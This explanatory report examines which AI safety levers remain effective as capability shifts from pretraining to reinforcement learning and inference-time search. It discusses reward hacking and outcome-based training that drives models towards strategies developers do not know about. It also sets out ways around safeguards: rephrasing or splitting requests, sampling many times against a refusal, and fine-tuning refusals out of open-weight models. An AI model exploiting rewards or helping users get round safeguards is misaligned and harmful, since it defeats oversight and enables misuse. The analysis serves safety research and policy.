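# Which safety levers survive when AI capability shifts from training data to inference-time search

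## What are the safety levers, and where does a model's capability come from?

A safety lever is a point in building or running an artificial intelligence (AI) model where a developer can act to limit harm. A developer can leave documents about weapons out of the model's training text, train the model to refuse certain requests, choose what earns a reward during training, or place a filter between the model and its users. These levers were developed around language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when those models got most of their ability from their training text. Since late 2024, more of that ability has come from practice on problems that a computer can mark, long reasoning before an answer, and search with tools such as a web browser. A lever that works on one source of ability may have little effect on another, so it helps to know how a model gained an ability before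 asking how to block it.

### How developers make a model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts those numbers. Most companies don't publish the details of their training, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the full recipe for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for each stage of training a model with 32 billion parameters.

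Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model trains on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, scientific papers and other text, learning to predict each token from the ones before it. The resulting base model contains a lot of information but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Mid-training comes next, though the term has no settled meaning. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than the former and more than the latter. For Olmo 3, it meant 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question-answering, then another 100 billion to get the model used to long documents. The developers deliberately included worked examples of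 step-by-step reasoning in the mid-training mix, so the model had already been trained on examples of it before the training stage aimed specifically at reasoning.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Olmo's developers then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward when the model attempts a task. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as a test suite that runs the model's code. With an automatic check, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifier is anything that can distinguish a successful attempt from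 a failed one. A poorly designed verifier can lead to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

Pretraining still took up most of Olmo 3's training time. Everything up to the long-document stage took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 chips, and post-training took about nine days. Larger developers may divide their effort quite differently. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) cites a report that xAI spent roughly as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for its model Grok 4.

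Inference is the use of a model after training, and inference-time compute, or test-time compute, is the computation the model uses while it works on a task. A reasoning model uses a lot of it because its developers have trained it to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers can add inference-time search, which means exploring many steps, attempts or sources and keeping the ones that work. They can also turn the model into an agent by connecting it to a browser or a code interpreter, with software that lets it plan and act over many steps.

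### Four sources of ability

Ettinger and colleagues' test results suggest why the origin of an ability matters, because they show that one model can be much better than another at reasoning but slightly worse at recall. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students, their later reasoning model Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6%, against 4.6% for an Olmo 2 model of the same size. On PopQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, it scored 30.9%, against 37.2% for the older model. However, it gained nine points on MMLU, a broad exam across many subjects. This is not a controlled experiment, since the two models differ in much besides reasoning, including their pretraining text.

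A harmless chemistry question, how many structural isomers decane has, illustrates the different routes to an answer. Decane has 10 carbon atoms and 22 hydrogen atoms. Structural isomers are molecules that join the same atoms in different arrangements, and decane has 75 of them.

A model may have stored the number from a table in its pretraining text. Researchers measure this kind of recall with closed-book tests, in which the model answers questions without outside help.

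A model can derive the number of decane isomers, 75, even if that figure never appeared in its training data. It starts with all ten carbons in a straight chain, which gives one isomer. It then shortens the chain to nine and attaches the remaining carbon at each position that makes a new molecule, which gives four more. It continues with shorter chains until it has counted every isomer. To do this, the model must have learned a procedure that combines the rule that carbon forms four bonds with a systematic way of counting.

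A single derivation can easily miss an isomer or count one twice. More computation at inference time helps because the model can make a hundred attempts, pool the structures, and remove duplicates and any that break the four-bond rule. The usual measure of the benefit from repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In practice, the benefit depends on the verifier, and although it is easy to check that a proposed structure is valid and new, it is harder to check that the list is complete.

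A model can also look up the answer in a reference work. Open-book tests measure what a model can do when given the relevant source, and an agent with a browser routinely works under similar conditions.

There is evidence that stored facts and learned procedures are different things inside a model. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how strongly each of five million pretraining documents had influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when the sample contained them. The most influential documents for these questions tended to show how to do that kind of calculation,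 in formulas or code, and the same documents influenced the answers to many questions of one type. The mathematical tasks were simple, such as finding the slope of a line. If the pattern holds more widely, a developer might be able to remove a fact by deleting the pages that state it, but a procedure would be harder to remove because the model learns it from many pages about other things.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues split some of a model's weight matrices into components and ranked these by how much the model's predictions depend on them on average across a large sample of text. They then removed the low-ranking components, which tend to matter for only a few particular inputs. The edited model could recite only 3–16% of the passages it had memorised. It kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning,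 93–99% on open-book questions, 74–86% on closed-book factual questions and 66–74% on arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, it laid out exactly the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Some apparent reasoning therefore seems to rely on narrow components like those that store facts.

How well a model recalls stored facts also depends on computation at the time of use. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, using closed-book questions, most of which offer nothing to derive. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, over as many as 100 attempts, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Part of the gain came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, with "Let me think"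 repeated over and over, its accuracy on one question set still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. More of it came from the model listing related facts first, which made the right one easier to recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found gains of only 1.1% and 1.3% for one model on two such tests, but it compared ordinary reasoning with reasoning plus a cue to think step by step, so the results do not really conflict. A quick closed-book answer can therefore understate what the weights hold, which matters when checking whether a model has lost some piece of knowledge.

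### Removing an ability and governing its use

Some safety levers remove an ability or keep it from forming, while others leave the ability in place and control its use. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, similarly distinguishes limiting a model's capabilities from shaping its behaviour.

Data filtering removes documents or passages on a chosen subject before training. Unlearning tries to erase a subject from a model that has already learned it. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves its knowledge intact. Filters outside the model, which are often smaller models, screen its inputs and outputs. The choice of rewards in reinforcement learning can both improve a skill and shape when the model uses it, in the same training run. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning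 can also create abilities that the base model lacked.

| Lever | Stage | What it acts on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Pretraining and mid-training | Stored facts, and procedures so far as the missing text taught them | Removes |
| Unlearning | After the model has learned the subject | Mainly stored facts | Removes, or only suppresses |
| Refusal training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Willingness to answer, whatever the source of the ability | Governs |
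| Choice of rewards | Reinforcement learning | Procedures, and habits of reasoning and tool use | Both |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Use | Requests and answers, whatever the source of the ability | Governs |
| Limits on tools and access | Use | Fetched information, and the amount of computation a user can spend | Governs |

Suppose a developer wanted to keep users from learning that decane has 75 isomers. Removing every page on decane's isomers from the training data would probably stop the model from recalling the number. The model could still work it out by counting, because any model useful for chemistry has to know how carbon bonds. With a browser, it could look the number up. Refusal training would cover all of these routes until a user found a phrasing that got past it, and the model would then still be fully able to answer. An output filter would catch the number in plain text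 but might miss it in code or spread across several answers.

The Frontier Model Forum's report accepts much of this. It notes that users can get around capability limits by supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt or through fine-tuning, that dangerous abilities can arise from combinations of harmless text, and that modest retraining may restore what a model has unlearned. It says that, as of June 2025, developers relied more on measures that apply after deployment.

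That option is more limited for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because whoever downloads it can switch off the filters and fine-tune away the refusals. The important property is then tamper resistance, meaning how much further training a safeguard withstands before it fails. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats training-data curation as one of the main ways to achieve it. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call data curation and filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". This praise is compatible with industry caution about filtering, because a safeguard that is hard to remove can still be easy to bypass. A filtered model that resists retraining may still be able to read the missing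 information when someone supplies it, and experiments are needed to find out how well it can then use that information.

No lever on the list works reliably alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, finds that attacks on safeguards have become harder, but users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. It recommends layering safeguards. This helps most when the layers fail for different reasons, and two levers that both depend on the danger being in stored text may well fail together.

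### The shift since 2024, and an early list of consequences

OpenAI announced o1, the model that set off the change, in September 2024. OpenAI's charts showed that o1's scores on a mathematics test rose with both the computation spent on reinforcement learning and the computation spent on each question. By 2026 reasoning models had become the norm, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

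Ord separates two uses of this extra computation because they have different consequences. A company can use it to answer customers' questions. Ord expects that to make stolen or downloaded weights somewhat less valuable, since whoever holds them still has to pay to run the model. But someone who needs only a few very good answers, about a weapon for instance, might be better placed than before. A company can also use the computation during training, by letting a model search hard for good answers and then training a new model on what it found. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord's earlier essay, describes how a developer might repeat this cycle many times. Abilities that at first required a lot of search would then be in the weights, and using them would take little computation.

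In January 2025, Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, published *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, one of the first lists of what this change might mean for safety. Kidd (2025) judged the change weakly positive overall. He expected top models to cost perhaps a thousand times more to deploy than people had thought, so fewer copies would run at once. They might also be smaller, and so easier to steal but harder for a thief to use. Human overseers could read more of a model's reasoning if developers kept it in ordinary language. The additional reinforcement learning would mostly reward sound steps ("process-based" training) and not just right final answers, which Kidd thought safer. He was unsure how the change would affect interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings.

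One commenter disputed the last of the hopeful expectations, arguing that the reward would depend largely on outcomes, which pushes a model towards strategies its developers may not know about. Kidd added a note that withdrew the claim and credited a comment by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and now counted more reinforcement learning on chains of thought as bad news for safety. The pseudonymous writer Gwern questioned whether high running costs were reassuring, arguing that they might not last because each problem o1 solves can become training data for its successor.

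Later sections test three of Kidd's expectations: that extra computation can substitute for a larger model, that readable reasoning makes oversight easier, and, in its corrected form, that reinforcement learning on chains of thought brings new dangers. Kidd's list does not include data filtering, unlearning or refusal training.

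## How much training can extra computation at the time of use replace?

Extra computation at the time of use can replace a good deal of training, but how much training a given amount replaces depends on the task, and beyond some point more computation stops helping. The simplest case is a model that attempts the same problem repeatedly.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

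pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model gives a usable answer to a harmful request in 5% of attempts, and a new safeguard cuts that to 0.5%. A user who needed 14 attempts for an even chance of success now needs 139. If each attempt costs a cent, the total rises from 14 cents to $1.39. When the success rate per attempt, p, is small, the number of attempts needed is roughly 0.69 divided by p, so a safeguard that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed means the user needs about ten times as many. If a safeguard cuts p to zero, no number of attempts will succeed.

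It is hard to show that p, a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is exactly zero. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model which gives every sequence of words some probability will eventually write any given answer. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues suspect that they had trained on too little code. These failures don't prove that p is zero, since a problem with a one-in-10,000 chance per attempt would still go unsolved in 37% of such runs. On most people's budgets, though, a chance that small is hardly different from zero.

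The formula applies to one problem at a time, and it gives far too high a figure if p is an average over many problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, solves them in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to a second model may not help much, as Iyengar found that Llama and Gemma-7B, a Google model, tend to fail on the same problems.

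A developer can't tell from the average success rate of attacks on a safeguard how well it withstands repeated attempts. An average of 0.5% per attempt could mean 0.5% on every harmful request, in which case 139 attempts give an even chance of getting an answer to any one of them. It could also mean 5% on a tenth of the requests and zero on the rest, in which case repeated attempts can get answers to at most a tenth.

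### Why repeated attempts need a verifier

Extra attempts help little when the user can't tell which answer is correct. Brown and colleagues tested this on software bugs and math problems. SWE-bench Lite consists of real bugs, and each project's own tests can check a proposed fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The MATH problems have no such tests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of them in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. But when the researchers had to choose one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model that scores answers, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same increase in attempts.

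Most verifiers fall somewhere between a good test suite and a majority vote, and they sometimes accept wrong answers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) generated at least 200 solutions to each of a set of short programming tasks, using models of varying strength. They then ran the solutions that passed the standard tests through a much more thorough set. Solutions from weaker models failed this second check more often. For some of these models, solutions that passed the standard tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Such a model can't catch up by making more attempts, because the additional solutions that pass the standard tests are no more likely to be correct.

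Iyengar turns this ceiling into a formula. Let the verifier accept a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and let the user pick at random among the accepted answers. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). After N attempts, the user's chance of ending up with a correct answer is:

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

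As N grows, this rises towards a limit of a/s. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The user's chance then levels off at 32% if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and at about 4% if the earlier safeguard lowers that to 0.5%. The safeguard therefore cuts the user's chance by a factor of more than seven however many attempts the user makes, whereas with a perfect verifier it only delayed the user.

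How well a malicious user can verify a model's answers depends on what they want. Anyone can see whether a model has refused, so repeated attempts work well against refusals. It is much harder to judge whether a set of instructions would work, unless the user can run them, as with a computer exploit. Wrong answers can also do harm. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized each wrong answer that the verifier accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free, and it was zero for a weak model when the penalty was high enough.

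### Training against search in a board game

Repeated attempts are a crude kind of search, since no attempt builds on the results of the others. Game-playing programs use more sophisticated search, and researchers have measured most cleanly in these programs how much search can replace training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are simple, and a researcher can make the game harder just by enlarging the board.

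Jones trained his players with DeepMind's AlphaZero method. A neural network takes a position and suggests good moves, and a tree search uses the network to explore how the game might continue. During training the program plays against itself, and the network learns from the results of its own searches. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the training time and the network size, from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against one another, 1,024 matches per pair, to rate each on the Elo scale used in chess. He set perfect play at zero using matches against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

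All the networks trained with a search of 64 nodes, where each node is a position that the search explores. Jones then took snapshots of the networks from the 9×9 board and had them play with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. More search made the same network much stronger. Each tenfold increase in training computation let a player cut its search by a factor of about 15 without getting weaker, down to the minimum of one node, so a player with a tenth of the training needed about 15 times as much search to play as well.

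Jones had expected a player to need much less computation during play than during training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that search during play only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that in Connect Four, AlphaZero's evaluations were most accurate for the most common positions and got steadily worse for rarer ones. This fits Jones's explanation, because a player can concentrate search on a rare position when it arises. However, Neumann and Gros kept the amount of search fixed, so they didn't test whether search helps most in the positions that training covered least.

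Making a search 15 times as large can add much less computation than the shorter training run saves, because each move takes so little. Jones mentions a network that can reach perfect play on the 9×9 board and needs about 500,000 operations to evaluate a position. A 64-node search with it takes roughly 32 million operations per move, and a search 15 times as large takes 480 million. Cutting a training run from 10¹⁶ operations to 10¹⁵ would save enough computation to run the larger search on about 20 million moves. Someone who wants to play a few games should therefore train less and search more, while someone who serves millions of players should do the opposite. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* makes the same point about language models, noting that a user with a single question could have the model write trillions of tokens before the computation became noticeable next to that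 used in training.

The rate at which search can replace training varies with the level of play. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson repeated and extended Jones's analysis in 2023 for Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*. For weak players, replacing a factor of 10 in training took about 40 times as much search. For strong players, 13 times as much search replaced a factor of about 40 in training. At perfect play the trade-off disappeared, because even a larger network needed a certain amount of search to reach that level, however much it was trained. Jones's figure of 15 is therefore best taken as a typical value for one game.

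### The rate for language models

Villalobos and Atkinson also looked at language models, using published results on techniques such as repeated sampling and chains of thought. Their estimates predate the first reasoning models and vary a lot with the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Reduction in training | Extra computation per use |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very particular skills | About 10× | 10–100× |
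| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | About 100× | 100–1,000× |
| Tasks where checking is cheap and many attempts can run side by side | 1,000–10,000× | 100,000–1,000,000× |

The exclusion in the first row matters for safety because it suggests that more thinking is a poor substitute for a missing fact. The last row is the most worrying but has the weakest evidence. That evidence comes from programming and formal mathematics, and the researchers had to extend their curve over twice the range of the data behind it. When they allowed only ten of the generated programs to be submitted for checking, extra attempts could replace at most a factor of ten in training, and this took about 28 times as much computation per use. They expected few economically important tasks to fall into this last group, though they named hacking as a possible one.

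A developer who knows in advance that a model will make many attempts can also train it differently. The usual rule of thumb for getting the most out of a training budget is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. That rule assumes one attempt per question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of repeated attempts to the calculation. A model with half the parameters can make twice as many attempts for the same money, and with this included, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on much more text. The researchers trained some models this way, and these did better than models that followed the usual rule. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were easy. The measure was pass@k, so the result also assumes that someone can pick out the right answer.

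*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the most direct estimate for recent reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has a stake in the answer because it has proposed an international ban on training runs above a certain size. He combined public benchmark results with estimates of each model's training computation. On all four benchmarks, and for models from every half-year he studied, scores rose with the number of tokens a model generated, then rose more slowly, and then levelled off or fell. Models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens.

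To estimate the rate of exchange between training and computation at the time of use, Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, and models with a tenth of that training needed 1.6 million. The two counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is very close to what Jones found in Hex. Ruiloba Portilla mistakenly gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25.

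Even 14 may be too high, because it counts tokens, and a larger model usually needs more computation to produce each one. Under the usual rule of thumb, a model with ten times as much training computation has about three times as many parameters and needs about three times as much computation per token. The smaller model would therefore need 14 times as many tokens but only four or five times as much computation. It is unclear how far this applies to the models in the comparison, since many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. The comparison also relies on one score on one benchmark, and the training figures are mostly outside estimates.

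The rate at which extra computation replaces training almost certainly varies between tasks. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day in 2025, the larger with about nine times as much training as the smaller. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller one gained more. Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of the two models suggests that extra tokens replace training less well on hard, long tasks, although he concludes that they replace it best there. If the better-trained model gains more from each token on hard tasks, the other model falls further behind as both use more tokens.

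Each of Ruiloba Portilla's curves joins the best results at different token counts, often from different models, so a plateau doesn't prove that any one model had stopped benefiting from more tokens. On most of the benchmarks, the token count at which scores peaked also grew over time, so a limit measured in 2025 may not hold for later models. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the data cover only single runs, without repeated sampling and filtering.

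### What this means for legal thresholds on training

One lever that depends directly on these numbers is the training-computation threshold, which several governments use to decide which developers face the strictest rules. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A California law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ together with a test of company revenue. MIRI's proposed ban would start at 10²⁴. Training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but regulators can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, and the thresholds spare the great majority of developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or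 €15 million.

Ord argued in February 2025 that heavy use of inference "threatens to break" this approach. His example was a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below both the EU and California thresholds. Given 10,000 times as much computation at the time of use, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. This estimate uses a rule of thumb that each order of magnitude of extra computation at the time of use is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude in training. Four orders of magnitude are then equivalent to 2.8 in training, which takes the model from 10²⁴ to almost 10²⁷ FLOP.

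Ruiloba Portilla replies that performance plateaus limit how much training extra computation at the time of use can replace. He doesn't dispute Ord's exchange rate. If it takes 1.4 factors of ten at the time of use to replace one in training, each factor of ten at the time of use is worth about 0.7 in training, which is Ord's figure. The corrected number, 1.2, is slightly more favourable to Ord. Replacing three factors of ten in training would take about 3,000 times as many tokens at the corrected rate, and the GPQA comparison covers only the first of the three. If performance levels off after one or two, a threshold still limits what a small model can do, and regulators could allow for the gain by setting the threshold somewhat lower.

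As evidence that models can go further, Ord cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But o3 is a different model and was also better trained. Ord is more cautious in the version of the argument he wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in October 2025. He accepts that the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training, since they benefit from extra computation too, and says regulators need not abandon thresholds.

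The plateau argument seems sound for a model that answers general questions with one long chain of thought. It is much weaker for narrow tasks whose answers take little computation to check. Villalobos and Atkinson found that extra computation at the time of use could replace the most training computation on these tasks, and Ruiloba Portilla has no data on them. Ord raises a similar case, in which someone uses 100,000 times the normal computation on a few important tasks. A model below the threshold that searches for software flaws, and can test whether each attack works, might behave like a much larger model at that one job. The results of Roberts and colleagues suggest that a developer could improve such a model further without more training computation.

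Regulators could patch the thresholds by adding a second, lower line, perhaps at 10²⁴ FLOP, for models specially trained to make use of long reasoning. They could also count computation at the time of use, but then the same model would be above or below the line depending on who was using it. Or they could test what models can do with plenty of computation and regulate on the results. Ord notes that EU law already allows regulators to classify a model by its capabilities, while SB 53 does not, and that the EU's code of practice tells developers to take inference into account when they assess risk. Testing is probably the best of these options, although a test that used little computation would miss the gains that cause the problem. Developers can also cap how much computation each user gets, but a cap wouldn't affect models that people run on their own machines.

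Thresholds have a different weakness when developers use the extra computation to train the next version of a model, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. According to Ord, this computation does count towards the EU threshold. But the duties begin only when a company puts the model on the EU market, so a company could build a much stronger model and use it internally without telling anyone. The method is also getting cheaper. By Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate, the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks has been falling by a factor of 73 a year, though his other estimates run from 27 to 32,000. He thinks the conditions are in place for repeating this process with each new model, but public data can't show whether any company is doing so.

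## Can a system gain abilities that were never in its training data?

Training a system on the results of its own search can sometimes give it abilities that no person demonstrated. The clearest case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go. The evidence for language models is mixed, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. The answer affects how much a developer can achieve by filtering training data.

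### A Go program that learned without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned to predict human moves from thousands of amateur and professional games, then improved through reinforcement learning. One of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a successor that used no human games. It started from random play and learned only by playing against itself.

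AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, combines a neural network with a tree search, and each improves the other. For a given position, the network estimates who will win and assigns a probability to every move. The search then runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the average score of every move that led there. Promising moves receive more simulations, so a move's share of the simulations is usually a better guide to its strength than the network's initial probability.

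The program chooses its moves from these shares and plays on until the rules decide a winner. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. For each move, π is the share of simulations the search spent on it and p is the probability the network gave it. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large. If the network gave a move a probability of 5% and the search spent 1,000 of its 1,600 simulations on it, training pushes that probability towards 62.5%. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which produces better games to learn from.

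After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. By 72 hours it had played 4.9 million games against itself, and it beat that version 100–0 in a match. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, over 29 million games, which beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same algorithm but started from human games, and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

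The larger AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Without search, when it played whichever move its network gave the highest probability, its rating was 3,055. A player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time, and one rated 2,130 points higher would be expected to win almost every game. As in Jones's Hex experiments, much of the strength came from search during play. Even so, the network alone was almost as strong as the 2015 AlphaGo, rated 3,144, which had used search to beat the European champion.

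Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and later preferred variations that nobody had known. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, a capturing pattern that human players learn early. A developer could not have kept AlphaGo Zero weak by deleting human games, because it used none.

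Go suits this method unusually well. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, so it could simulate any move without error. The rules also determine who wins, which gave it an exact reward. Trials were fast, at about 0.4 seconds per move during training. Because the program played against itself, one side won every game, so even random play produced something to learn from. Everything about good play follows from the rules, so the program could learn through simulation whatever it would have learned from human games. Few tasks outside games meet these conditions. Programming and formal mathematics come closest, since a test suite or a proof checker can check an attempt automatically. Laboratory work is much further from meeting them, because each trial takes time and materials and no simulator reproduces it exactly.

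### The dispute over language models

A Go player chooses each move from at most 361 points. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, and may write thousands of tokens before it receives a reward. A randomly initialized network would almost never produce a correct solution, so developers start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) think that pretraining makes success possible but also keeps most attempts close to what the model already tended to write.

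They compared models before and after RLVR, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. If RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts both models get. It was ahead on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook it, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. One of their runs used Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and competition mathematics:

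| | First attempt, practised problems | 256 attempts, practised problems | First attempt, unseen problems | 256 attempts, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of them among those 23.

With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach some right answers by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought on the hardest problems. They found at least one sound chain for 24 of the 25 school problems that the base model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The pattern also held in programming, where passing a full test suite by luck is nearly impossible. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already write, and that it often narrows the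 range of problems the model can solve. They limited this conclusion to current methods and left open whether much more training would change it.

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) found a similar difference inside models when they traced which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, a model uses on mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on worked solutions brought many new heads into use, and most stayed in use. Reinforcement learning brought in only a few and dropped those that did not help earn rewards. Counting heads is rough evidence, though, since switching off the new ones sometimes improved a model's scores.

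Some of the early gain from RLVR comes only from better formatting. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* that short training of a small model mostly strengthened internal features linked to arithmetic symbols, step breaks and the markers around an answer. Adding these features to the base model by hand raised its score under strict marking from 5% to 19%, about the same as after training. They also took 29 school mathematics problems that a related model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But another 2,000 steps of training raised the share of correct answers, whatever their format, from 30% to 41%, so longer training seems to have improved the reasoning as well.

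ProRL (2025), a well-known argument for the other side, also relies on longer training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises ProRL's claim that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling.

### How small improvements add up

Making a model more reliable at each step can turn a task it almost never completes into one it completes often. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. If the steps are independent, the model completes the task in about 0.1% of attempts (0.5¹⁰). If training raises the success rate to 90% per step, it completes the task in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰).

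| Steps | Success at 50% per step | Attempts for an even chance | Success at 90% per step | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 22 | 59% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 710 | 35% | 2 |
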